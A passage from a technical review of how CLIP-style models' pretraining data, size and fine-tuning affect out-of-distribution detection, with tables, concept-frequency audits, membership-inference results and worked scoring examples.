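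| Training data | Pairs | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 AUROC | ViT-B/16 FPR95 | ViT-L/14 accuracy | ViT-L/14 AUROC | ViT-L/14 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIT (OpenAI) | 400 million | 59 | 85 | 57 | 72 | 88 | 47 |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 61 | 84 | 65 | 68 | 86 | 59 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 400 million | 67 | 85 | 62 | 76 | 89 | 50 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 64 | 85 | 64 | 72 | 88 | 52 |
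| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 70 | 88 | 52 | 78 | 91 | 39 |

The AUROC values are lower than Ming and colleagues' because the average includes NINCO and ImageNet-O. Tu and colleagues name the test sets behind the averages only for the last four rows, so the comparison with WIT assumes they used the same sets for the other rows.

In every row, the larger model accepts 6 to 13 percentage points fewer outliers. Training on five times as much LAION data lowers FPR95 by only one point for ViT-B/16 but by seven for ViT-L/14. Changing the data source has a bigger effect than adding more data. At two billion pairs, FPR95 is 12 to 13 points lower with DFN-2B than with LAION-2B, about the same reduction as moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B.

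WIT's advantage over LAION is clearest in FPR95. The ViT-L/14 models trained on WIT and LAION-2B have the same accuracy and AUROC, but the WIT model's FPR95 is five points lower, and it was trained on a fifth as many pairs.

The gap can be much larger in weaker models. OpenAI's smallest convolutional CLIP model, which uses a ResNet-50 encoder, has an average accuracy of 43% and an AUROC of 83%. A ViT-B/16 trained on unfiltered CommonPool data has the same accuracy but an AUROC of only 73%, and it accepts 86% of outliers, compared with 64% for the ResNet-50. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to detection when models are trained on data from different sources, although it works well for models trained on data from the same source.

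### ALIGN and the OpenCLIP models

Lee and colleagues used their outlier-prompt score to compare six image-text models, including Google's ALIGN and two OpenCLIP models. The table shows AUROC, with average FPR95 in the last column.

| Model | Training data | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | WIT | 95.26 | 91.32 | 88.92 | 90.85 | 91.58 | 36.33 |
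| CLIP ViT-B/16 | WIT | 95.46 | 93.40 | 93.18 | 88.48 | 92.62 | 32.87 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | WIT | 96.34 | 94.69 | 94.29 | 88.21 | 93.38 | 30.33 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 97.69 | 90.28 | 92.01 | 83.95 | 90.98 | 34.61 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 95.99 | 90.63 | 91.59 | 85.14 | 90.84 | 36.25 |
| ALIGN-Base | Google's own | 98.95 | 93.39 | 92.04 | 82.12 | 91.63 | 29.31 |

Among CLIP models trained on WIT, going from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14 raises average AUROC by 1.8 points. For ViT-B/16, switching the training data from LAION-2B to WIT raises it by the same amount, even though WIT is only a fifth the size of LAION-2B.

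Lee and colleagues conclude that larger or more recent models generally do better, citing OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 as an example. This example is weak because the model has a lower average AUROC than OpenAI's ResNet-50, although its FPR95 is 1.7 points better.

The best model also depends on the metric. ALIGN accepts the fewest outliers on average, but OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 have a higher AUROC. ALIGN's average is low because of iNaturalist, where it accepts 4.58% of outliers, compared with 19.52% for CLIP ViT-L/14. On Textures it accepts 60.74%, compared with 49.48% for CLIP ViT-L/14. The LAION models are also strong on iNaturalist and weak on Textures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data or the architecture could be responsible.

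### Why a better classifier may be a better detector

Classification accuracy and MCM both improve when images match the right class name more strongly relative to the others, so a model can get better at OOD detection by improving on ID images alone.

In the earlier invented task with dog, cat and horse, suppose a weak model gives a blurry photograph of a dog the cosines 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. The goat again gets 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24. Both images have an MCM score of 0.337, so the detector cannot separate them. If a better model gives the dog 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18 but leaves the goat's cosines unchanged, the dog's score rises to 0.351 and the detector ranks the two images correctly.

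In this way, the feature explanation would produce the correlation without any exposure to the outliers, but exposure could produce it too. A collection that covers more concepts is likely to contain more images of both dogs and goats, and the model may improve on both. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Changing a model's test-time prompts can also affect its accuracy and detection differently. Tu and colleagues replaced OpenAI's set of 80 prompt templates with the single phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. For ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%, but FPR95 improved from 57% to 55%. For the ResNet-50, accuracy fell by two points and FPR95 improved by three. Prompts written by large language models often raised accuracy but did not clearly improve detection.

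The relationship between accuracy and OOD detection also weakens across training methods. ViTamin-L, an image-text model with a newer architecture, had the highest accuracy (79%) in one of the extended study's comparisons, but its FPR95 was 49%, worse than the 40% of a SigLIP model with 75% accuracy. BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model, had 53% accuracy and an AUROC of only 66%.

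A change of source is just as hard to interpret, because it changes several things together:

- the range of concepts, and how evenly the pairs cover them;
- the filtering, which removes some images and their captions;
- the captions, which may name a species precisely or hardly describe the picture.

OpenAI balanced its training data by capping the number of pairs per search query, and MetaCLIP's developers balanced theirs too. Models trained on either dataset have lower FPR95 than LAION-400M models at the same size. This fits the idea that even coverage helps, but the datasets also differ in their images and captions, so balance is only one possible explanation. LAION-400M's creators also filtered its pairs with OpenAI's CLIP model, so the dataset is not independent of the model it is compared with.

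De la Jara and colleagues found that the best scoring method changes with the encoder. Ming and colleagues designed MCM for OpenAI's models and tested it on them, so some of WIT's advantage could come from how well MCM suits those models.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet

In ordinary fine-tuning, developers attach a classifier to CLIP's image encoder and train both on labelled ImageNet images. This raises accuracy but does not reliably improve outlier detection. Tu and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models detected outliers worse than zero-shot CLIP. This comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models use the maximum softmax probability as their score and the zero-shot models use MCM.

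The fine-tuning method matters. The extended study tested several alternative methods on four CLIP models trained on WIT. LP-FT first trains only the new classifier on frozen features and then trains the whole network. WiSE-FT averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. FLYP keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and matches ImageNet images with text made from their class names. PromptSRC learns prompts and keeps the original encoders frozen. All four methods improved both accuracy and detection. LP-FT models were better detectors than zero-shot WIT models of the same accuracy would be, so the benefit did not come only from better classification.

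The fine-tuning data matter as well. In both studies, models trained on ImageNet-12K before ImageNet-1K were better detectors on every outlier set than those trained on ImageNet-1K alone, with little or no gain in accuracy. Rozumnyi and colleagues found the same pattern in a controlled comparison of ViT-B/16 models.

Tu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-12K's broader set of labels bridges the gap between web data and ImageNet-1K, which preserves more of what CLIP learned. Another possible reason is that the model has already seen some of ImageNet-O's outlier classes, because ImageNet-12K, like ImageNet-21k, may include them. This would explain a gain on ImageNet-O better than one on Textures.

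### Models with documented training data

The data behind some of the strongest models are private, which limits what outsiders can learn from comparing them. According to *LR0.FM* (2025), a study of low-resolution images, SigLIP learned from 10 billion image-text pairs in Google's WebLI collection, while the OpenCLIP models learned from one to five billion pairs in collections such as LAION-2B, whose contents researchers can inspect. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) describes OpenCLIP experiments on up to two billion pairs, in which performance rose predictably with scale. The choice of data changed the rate of improvement even with the same architecture and training set-up. Those experiments measured classification and retrieval (finding the right image for a text or the reverse), not outlier detection.

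*GoldiCLIP* (2026), which trains an image-text model on 30 million images, also reports zero-shot accuracy for a standard CLIP model trained on 30 million pairs and an OpenCLIP model trained on two billion. The first classifies 50.0% of ImageNet images correctly and the second 70.2%. The gap is under three points on CIFAR-10's ten broad classes (92.2% against 94.8%), but 68 points when the task is to identify a car's model (19.3% against 87.4%). If detection follows accuracy here too, a shortage of data should do the most harm where ID classes and outliers differ only in fine detail.

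*GoldiCLIP* attributes its model's gap with SigLIP 2 and PE-Core to their much broader range of concepts and to the coarse wording of the machine-written captions in its own training data. This is a hypothesis, and both causes would have the same effect on accuracy.

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) varies the sizes of the text and image encoders separately, training on public datasets of about 3 million and 12 million pairs. Beyond a certain size, larger text encoders lowered average performance on 30 zero-shot tasks. The same could happen in outlier detection, because MCM takes its reference points from the text encoder. The comparisons above may therefore treat model size too coarsely, since both encoders usually grow together in them. An experiment could test this by varying each encoder separately, training on public data, and measuring MCM's performance.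 Public data would also let researchers count how often each outlier's class occurs, whereas Tu and colleagues compared only whole datasets.

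## How much of the outlier test sets did CLIP meet in pretraining?

CLIP's pretraining data almost certainly contain many pictures of the kinds of plants, scenes and textures found in the four standard outlier test sets. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many, because the company has not released the training set, WIT. The direct evidence about WIT is OpenAI's description of how it collected the image-text pairs and its check for duplicated test images. The rest of the evidence comes from studies that counted concepts in other web datasets, and those studies were about classification, not outlier detection.

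### OpenAI's check for duplicates

Radford and colleagues used a duplicate detector to estimate how many test images from 35 datasets were also in WIT, CLIP's pretraining set. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%. *Weakly-supervised HOI Detection via Prior-guided Bi-level Representation Learning* (2023) quotes their finding that overlap rarely shifted accuracy by more than 0.1%. The shift was larger on seven datasets. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) reports that a 5% overlap with CIFAR-100 improved CLIP's accuracy, but that no overlap significantly improved accuracy on the Describable Textures Dataset, the source of the Textures outliers.

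Image overlap of this size could explain only a little of CLIP's lead in outlier detection, because AUROC is an average over the outliers. If 3.2% of an outlier set were duplicates, the detector ranked every duplicate perfectly, and the other outliers had an AUROC of 85%, the overall AUROC would be 85.5%, a gain of half a point.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls the analysis behind this estimate "not rigorous" because it assumes that the overlapping images have the same distribution as the test set. The paper instead searched YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs, part of which went into WIT. It found images similar to those in test sets with naturally occurring changes in style, and says the full training data probably contain more.

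Automatic searches can also exaggerate overlap. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) checked three public training sets, totaling about 30 million pairs, against 25,417 evaluation images. A copy-detection model proposed 1,195 candidate matches, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping images. The four outlier sets are not among the evaluation sets the paper names, so this result is stronger evidence about automatic searches than about CLIP.

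Several researchers have relied on OpenAI's duplicate check for more than it covers. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) used CLIP for anomaly detection, a related task in which one class is normal and everything else is anomalous. Their score compares an image with two phrases, "a photo of a" plus the normal class and "a photo of something". They note that CLIP's pretraining data may overlap in meaning with the anomalies, which would inflate their results, but respond that removing the overlapping data hardly changed CLIP's performance. The check covered only overlapping images, so it doesn't show how well CLIP would detect anomalies if it had not met those concepts in pretraining.

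OpenAI's search queries for CLIP's pretraining data included every entry in WordNet, so OpenAI searched for the anomaly classes in the ImageNet version of the test. It also searched for the classes in outlier sets drawn from ImageNet-21k, such as ImageNet-O.

### Public collections as stand-ins

OpenAI's search queries don't show what the searches returned, so researchers use datasets they can download, mainly LAION-400M and LAION-2B, to estimate how often a concept occurs.

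The case for this substitution is that web collections resemble one another. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.76 between concept counts in LAION-400M and those in three smaller collections. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) finds that OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on private data, tends to fail on the same kinds of ImageNet classes that are rare in LAION.

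These correlations support statements about plants or scenes in general much better than statements about a particular species. Even at 0.76, more than 40% of the variation in one collection's counts is unrelated to the other's. There are also two known differences in how the collections came about:

- OpenAI's cap on pairs per query limits very common subjects, whereas LAION's creators took image-text pairs from a general crawl of the web.
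- Filtering LAION-400M with OpenAI's CLIP made concepts that CLIP recognises badly more likely to drop out, so LAION partly reflects what CLIP had already learned.

OpenAI's cap doesn't make WIT balanced, either. Parashar and colleagues examined the query statistics of MetaCLIP, whose developers also collected data with 500,000 queries and a cap of 20,000. The average query returned about 1,200 images, and more than half returned fewer than 50. The sparse queries included "tailed frog", "gyromitra" (a fungus) and "poke bonnet" (a hat), all of which are ImageNet-1k classes. So when ImageNet is the in-distribution dataset, some of its classes may be rarer in the pretraining data than many of the outliers.

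### How to count a concept in 400 million pairs

Udandarao and colleagues began with 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation tasks, using the class names as the concepts for classification datasets. They counted each concept in three steps.

1. In the caption search, software reduces the words of every caption to their dictionary forms and builds an index from each word to the captions that contain it. For a concept of several words, it keeps the captions that contain all of them.
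2. In the image search, a tagging model called RAM++ marks which of the 4,029 concepts are visible in each picture. It works from descriptions of the concepts written by GPT-4.
3. The final count includes only pairs that both searches found.

The third step matters for captions like "a can opener lying on a letter", an invented example. The caption search counts it because it contains both words of the concept "letter opener". The image search should exclude it because the picture shows no letter opener.

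Requiring both matches makes the count strict. A photograph of a letter opener captioned "gift for dad" doesn't count, although the image encoder still trained on it. RAM++ also tags an image only when its estimated probability is at least 0.7, a threshold the team chose to avoid false matches even though this misses some real ones. Image and caption had no concept in common in 5.3% of LAION-400M pairs and in 36.5% of a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC100M, where captions often describe the occasion instead of the picture.

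Parashar and colleagues searched captions only, but took more care over names. They asked a language model for synonyms of each concept, collected every caption containing one of them, and had a second language model discard captions that used the word in another sense, such as those about a "tiger shark" or Tiger Woods when the concept was the animal. They adjusted the definitions until at least 85% of the captions kept for each concept were correct in a small hand-checked sample. They acknowledge that their method misses anything visible in an image but not mentioned in its caption.

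The choice of synonym can considerably affect both a class name's frequency and the model's accuracy. "ATM" is ten times more frequent in LAION than "cash machine", the ImageNet class name. Replacing class names with their most frequent synonyms raised an OpenCLIP model's average accuracy on eight datasets from 62.6% to 66.0% without changing the model.

### Accuracy grows with the logarithm of frequency

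Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the performance of 34 models, ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. The models were trained on five datasets of three million to 400 million pairs. Performance generally rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. The table shows zero-shot classification accuracy in percent, averaged over the concepts in each frequency range.

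| Training data and model | Count 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

With LAION-400M and ViT-B/16, accuracy rises by 18.6 points from the 1–10 range to the 1,000–10,000 range, or about six points per tenfold increase. The paper argues from this evidence that CLIP's performance should not be called "zero-shot" generalisation.

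Concepts with a count of zero in LAION-400M (first column) have about the same accuracy as those with a count of one to ten, and slightly higher accuracy with ViT-L/14. Either the strict method missed pictures that were there, or the model recognises these concepts through related ones. In both cases, a zero count in an audit of an outlier set does not show that CLIP never learned anything about a concept. Udandarao and colleagues leave zero counts out of their main plots because the estimates are noisy.

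Rare concepts may also be harder in themselves. The rarest include many bird species and aircraft models, which are difficult to tell apart however many examples a model has seen. But the trend persisted in a model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts, and also after the training images most similar to the test sets were removed, so this difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

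Parashar and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the rarest 20% of classes in each dataset with the rest, using an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Accuracy was 55.2% on the rare ImageNet classes and 64.8% on the others. The gap was much wider for bird species, at 40.1% against 69.1%. For textures, the model was about as accurate on the rare classes (55.2%) as on the others (54.3%).

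### The four outlier sets

The two audits give no counts for iNaturalist or Places. They cover the class names of SUN397 and the Describable Textures Dataset, but pool or plot the results instead of listing totals for each dataset. The rest of this section therefore relies mostly on inference from related datasets.

CLIP almost certainly saw images from the same domain as all four sets, since they consist of ordinary photographs. Satellite images are probably less familiar to it than any of these sets. Parashar and colleagues could retrieve at most one LAION image each for "annual crop" and "herbaceous vegetation", two classes in the satellite dataset EuroSAT. The few satellite pictures they found were also much sharper than EuroSAT's.

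CLIP's pretraining data surely included plants, but its coverage of each species in the iNaturalist test set is uncertain. The nearest evidence comes from a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. The names from that dataset that are rarest in LAION-400M include "great masterwort" and "thorn apple", though thorn apple is more common under the name "datura". An OpenCLIP model classified 68.0% of the flower images correctly with the original names and 76.6% with frequent synonyms, so much of the apparent rarity came from the choice of names. Wild species may be scarcer than garden flowers, and people who photograph them often label them with Latin names that few other captions use. Some of the test photographs could also be in WIT, because iNaturalist is a public website.

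Scenes are the easiest case because SUN and Places show subjects such as fields, forests and coastlines, which appear in many web photographs, often as background. CLIP can also name many of them. Radford and colleagues reported 58.5% accuracy on the SUN scene dataset using class names alone, against 23.0% for an earlier method. SUN has hundreds of scene categories, so a model couldn't do this without having learned what many of the names refer to. Caption counts probably understate this exposure, since a caption for a photograph of a wedding in a meadow is more likely to mention the wedding than the meadow.

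A texture can be common in the pretraining images even if its name is rare in the captions. Udandarao and colleagues list "stratified texture" among the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, but the pretraining data probably contain the pattern many times without the word, since layered rock and layered cake are common subjects that people rarely caption "stratified". Parashar and colleagues note that the texture labels are also ambiguous ("polka dotted" things are also "dotted", and people use "smeared" and "stained" interchangeably), which may be why frequency did not predict accuracy for textures.

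The missing names matter less for maximum concept matching (MCM) than for classification. MCM doesn't use the outlier's name, so pretraining images captioned without that name may still have affected how it treats the outlier. Detectors such as NegLabel add outlier words, so exposure to the word itself matters for them too. Neither audit tested whether exposure to the images or the words makes an outlier easier to reject.

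### Why membership tests cannot settle the matter

If the training data are secret, one could try a membership inference attack, which uses the model to test whether a particular example was in its training set. The simplest version for CLIP measures the cosine similarity between an image and its caption, and classifies the pair as likely training data if the similarity is high, because training raised the similarity of the pairs in the training set.

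Some published membership inference attacks on CLIP report almost perfect accuracy. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, shows that they mostly detect which collection the data came from, not whether CLIP was trained on it. In the usual test, the training examples come from LAION-400M and the other examples come from different collections, such as COCO. The collections differ in caption style and image resolution, so an attack can succeed by telling them apart.

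Gomez therefore trained a ViT-B/16 CLIP model on 400 million pairs (members) from the public pool CommonPool and held back other pairs from it as non-members. The next table gives AUROC in percent, with members treated as ID images and non-members as outliers.

| Attack on a ViT-B/16 CLIP model | Non-members from other collections | Non-members from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Caption words only, without using the model | 98.4 | 50.1 |
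| Image-caption similarity | 75.9 | 51.1 |
| Classifier trained on presumed members | 93.5 | 50.1 |
| Similarity averaged over random dropout | 98.3 | 52.6 |
| Loss and gradient size (Gomez's own) | 88.8 | 53.5 |

The classifier in the first row, which uses only the words of the captions and never runs CLIP, is almost perfect in the usual test and no better than chance in the controlled one. The dropout attack, which averages the similarity over runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, is also an established technique for out-of-distribution detection. Only Gomez's attack stayed reliably above chance, but not by enough to be useful for an audit.

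The similarity signal fades because each pair contributes less to a model trained on more data. Gomez derives an upper bound on the average similarity gap between members and non-members that is proportional to T/N, where T is the number of passes through the data and N the number of training pairs. The proof sketch assumes that training does not change the similarity of unseen pairs, which cannot be strictly true of a model that generalises, so the measurements are better evidence. The AUROC of the similarity attack fell from 94.1% with 4 million training pairs to 62.5% with 40 million and 51.1% with 400 million.

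An attack on OpenAI's CLIP with the standard outlier sets would face further problems. Gomez could hold back suitable non-members because he trained the model, but only OpenAI could supply them for WIT. The similarity attack also needs the images' original web captions, and the outlier sets provide class labels instead. Even a perfect attack would show only whether a particular image-caption pair was in the data, not whether the data included the same concept in other photographs.

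### The baselines have had exposure too

"Vision-only" refers to how a detector scores images, so a vision-only encoder can still have had plenty of exposure to the outliers in training. It is often easier to find out what its training data contains than what CLIP's does.

| Pretraining data | Can outsiders inspect the data? | Likely or known exposure to outliers |
|---|---|---|
| WIT (CLIP) | No | Names of WordNet classes among the search queries; plants, scenes and textures very likely |
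| ImageNet-1k | Yes | No labels for the outlier classes in principle, but plants and scenes in the backgrounds |
| ImageNet-21k | Yes | Labelled images of many outlier classes, including those of ImageNet-O and SSB-hard |
| LVD-142M (DINOv2) | Meta describes its sources | ImageNet-21k itself, and web images similar to SUN397 and the texture dataset |

More than 20,000 of ImageNet-21k's classes lie outside ImageNet-1k. A vision-only model pretrained on ImageNet-21k may have trained on the test photographs in SSB-hard and ImageNet-O, with their correct labels. That would be stronger exposure than anyone has documented for CLIP.

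Even training on ImageNet-1k alone is not a clean control, because the dataset's photographs of birds and fish also show unlabeled grass, trees and water.

Comparing CLIP with a model trained only on ImageNet-1k therefore contrasts broad exposure with narrow exposure, but a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k has broad exposure too. Between CLIP and an ImageNet-21k model, the one with more pretraining images does not always perform better, as the NINCO results showed.

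## Does having seen a concept make it easier or harder to reject?

CLIP's pretraining data very probably contain most of the concepts in the standard outlier sets, but this exposure can help explain CLIP's results only if familiar outliers are easier to reject than unfamiliar ones. There are good reasons to expect familiarity to make rejection either easier or harder, and the few relevant experiments suggest that the effect depends on the detector. CLIP rejects familiar outliers far better when the detector is given their names, whereas a linear probe on CLIP's image features accepts many of them.

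### Why familiarity might help

CLIP's training loss is one reason to expect that a concept seen in training is easier to reject. Suppose a batch contains a wolf photograph captioned "a grey wolf in the snow" and a dog photograph captioned "my dog on the beach". The loss raises the cosine similarity between the wolf image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between the wolf image and the dog's caption. Over many such batches, wolf images should form a separate cluster, some distance from the text prototype for "dog".

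If the pretraining data contained no wolves, no training step would push wolf images away from "dog". The image encoder would have to represent a wolf with features it learned from other images. Those features, such as fur, a muzzle and four legs, point towards "dog".

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows this second situation in a vision-only network. A ResNet-18 learned to classify only airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and dogs served as the outliers. Because training never required the network to tell cats from dogs, its features for the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

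Models trained on all of ImageNet-1k have a milder version of the problem seen in models trained on only three classes. The paper trained linear classifiers directly on the features of ImageNet images and real outliers, which no practical detector could do. These classifiers still could not fully separate the two groups on the difficult outlier sets. The features lacked the information needed to separate them fully, so no detection score could have recovered it, though broader pretraining might add it.

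Even with the right features, a detector needs some indication of which differences matter, and this depends on the outliers. When the researchers kept only the feature directions that best suited each outlier set, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. Directions chosen for one outlier set made the same score worse on others.

Most scores get no such indication. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) summarises Dietterich and Guyer's Familiarity Hypothesis, which holds that these scores detect new categories by the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Hiding part of a familiar object can therefore make it look new. MCM fits this description because it compares an image only with the ID names. CLIP's exposure to wolves during pretraining can help MCM only indirectly, by making "dog" stand out less from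 the other ID names when the image shows a wolf.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose in *COSTARR* that classifiers also discard useful evidence. They argue that training gives some features small weights, which helps separate the known classes but suppresses information that could reveal an unknown one. Their detector uses the features both before and after this suppression. They developed the idea for trained classifiers, so it applies more directly to a linear probe than to MCM.

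### Why familiarity might hurt

An invented example shows how familiarity could make an outlier harder to reject. Suppose an encoder represents each animal with two numbers, one for dog-like features and one for signs of a wild animal. A typical dog is at (3, 0) and a typical cat at (−3, 0). A linear probe trained on dogs and cats can separate them using only the first number. It uses that number as the logit for "dog" and its negative as the logit for "cat".

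| Image and encoder | Features | Probe's maximum softmax | Distance from a typical dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (3, 0) | 0.998 | 0 |
| Wolf, encoder pretrained without wolves | (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2 |
| Wolf, encoder pretrained with many wolves | (3, 5) | 0.998 | 5 |

The first encoder represents the wolf's dog-like features only faintly, so the probe is less confident and the detector can reject the image. The second encoder represents those features as clearly as it does for a dog, and because the probe doesn't use the second number, the wolf gets the same score as a dog. However, the wolf's distance from a typical dog increases from 2 with the first encoder to 5 with the second, which makes it easier to reject by distance.

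Having seen a concept thus hurts the softmax score and helps the distance score, even with the same encoder. The results could have been different, since an encoder trained without wolves might give a wolf the same embedding as dogs, and then neither score would work.

### What a name for the outlier does

Text gives a detector another way to use what the encoders learned about wolves. Suppose the ID names are "dog", "cat" and "car", and the temperature is 0.01. A wolf photograph has invented cosines of 0.27, 0.21 and 0.18 with these names. "Cat" trails "dog" by 0.06, which is 6 after dividing by the temperature, so its weight in the softmax is e⁻⁶ = 0.0025 relative to "dog". The weight of "car" is e⁻⁹ = 0.0001. The MCM score is

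1 / (1 + 0.0025 + 0.0001) = 0.997

and the detector accepts the wolf as a dog.

Now add the name "wolf", whose cosine with the photograph is 0.30. Its weight relative to "dog" is e³ = 20.1, and the best ID name's share becomes

1 / (1 + 0.0025 + 0.0001 + 20.1) = 0.047

The next table adds two dog photographs for comparison.

| Invented image | Cosines with dog, cat, car, wolf | Score with ID names only | Score after adding "wolf" |
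|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 0.30, 0.21, 0.18, 0.27 | 0.9999 | 0.952 |
| Blurry photograph of a dog | 0.25, 0.21, 0.18, 0.23 | 0.981 | 0.866 |
| Photograph of a wolf | 0.27, 0.21, 0.18, 0.30 | 0.997 | 0.047 |

With only the ID names, the wolf scores higher than the blurry dog, so any threshold that accepts both dogs also accepts the wolf. At a temperature of 1 the order is the same, with 0.350 for the wolf and 0.346 for the blurry dog. The extra name lowers the dogs' scores slightly and the wolf's much more. A related name can also help. If the list contained "fox" instead, with a cosine of 0.26, the wolf would score 0.730.

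Adding the name "wolf" works only if pretraining linked pictures of wolves with the word. If the photograph's cosine similarity with "wolf" were 0.20, adding the name would leave the score at 0.996. Having seen the concept in pretraining clearly helps here, provided that somebody supplies the name.

### CLIP with the names of the outliers

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with a CLIP ViT-B/32. They gave it the ID class names and the outlier class names, applied a softmax over both lists, and used the total probability assigned to the ID names as the score. They used no training images from either dataset.

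| ID dataset | Outliers | AUROC, ID names only | Added outlier names | AUROC with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 10 CIFAR-10 class names | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 100 CIFAR-100 class names | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.05 | "number" | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 96.90 | "number" | 99.95 |

The first two rows are the same result, so they have the same final AUROC. Both use the same 110 names and images, and swapping the ID and outlier datasets only swaps the two shares of the softmax. Their gains differ because their starting AUROCs differ.

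The largest gain, 25 points, comes when CIFAR-100 is ID. Its classes include animals and vehicles that resemble CIFAR-10's cats, dogs and trucks. CLIP's encoders already held enough information to separate most of these images, but the detector could not use it when given only the ID names. For comparison, Fort and colleagues tried to pick out the CIFAR-10 images themselves and estimated human performance at 96%.

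The test shows how much a name helps with very common concepts, such as cats and ships. House numbers, too, are easy to describe with one everyday word. The test doesn't compare these with concepts that are rare in or missing from CLIP's pretraining data, so it cannot show how much of the gain depends on exposure.

Images of the outliers can help a detector reject them, as names can. The vision-only Transformer that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 already had an AUROC of 96.23% on CIFAR-10. A small classifier trained on the ID images plus one labelled image from each outlier class raised it to 98.70%, and ten images per class raised it to 99.46%. Without the fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave only 88.73%. The model's pretraining data, ImageNet-21k, also include cats, dogs and trucks, so it had seen these concepts before it received the examples. The examples added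 the information that these concepts are outliers for this task.

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, object that in practice nobody knows the outliers' names in advance. Their detector generates candidate names from each test image. In one of their examples, a photograph of a boat counts as an outlier even though "boat" is not among the generated words, because other generated words fit the picture better than the ID names do. Methods that supply many negative names also depend on concepts that CLIP learned in pretraining, even when the list leaves out the true outlier classes, as Ding and Pang (2024) require in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*. *CLIPScope* (Fu, Patel and colleagues, 2024), for example, adds 10,000 WordNet nouns.

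### Outliers that resemble the pretraining data

None of this shows how familiarity affects a detector that has no names for the outliers. The most direct experiments are in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which compares outliers that resemble an encoder's pretraining data with outliers that do not. The paper defines an outlier as familiar when both its class and its visual style are close to the pretraining data, so the definition combines concept exposure with domain exposure.

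The researchers mainly used encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1k, because few self-supervised models trained on larger collections were public. The familiar outliers were ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O, which contain photographs from 30 and 20 ImageNet classes. These came from ImageNet's validation data and additional test data, so the encoders had seen the classes but not the images. For each ID dataset, the researchers removed overlapping classes. The unfamiliar outliers were low-resolution images from LSUN and iSUN, along with CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 was ID and CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 was ID.

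For each encoder, Miyai and colleagues froze the features, trained a linear probe on the ID images, and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. The next table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID, averaged here over the three unfamiliar sets and over the two familiar ones. BYOL, SwAV, MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO are self-supervised methods.

| Encoder | Pretraining | ID accuracy | Unfamiliar outliers | Familiar outliers | Difference |
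|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 90.7 | 89.1 | 95.4 | +6.3 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 92.2 | 87.5 | 86.5 | −1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 91.9 | 86.0 | 82.5 | −3.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 71.4 | −15.1 |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 92.5 | 92.1 | 98.0 | +5.9 |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 93.8 | 89.2 | 83.4 | −5.8 |
| ViT-S | DINO | 92.3 | 86.5 | 82.0 | −4.6 |

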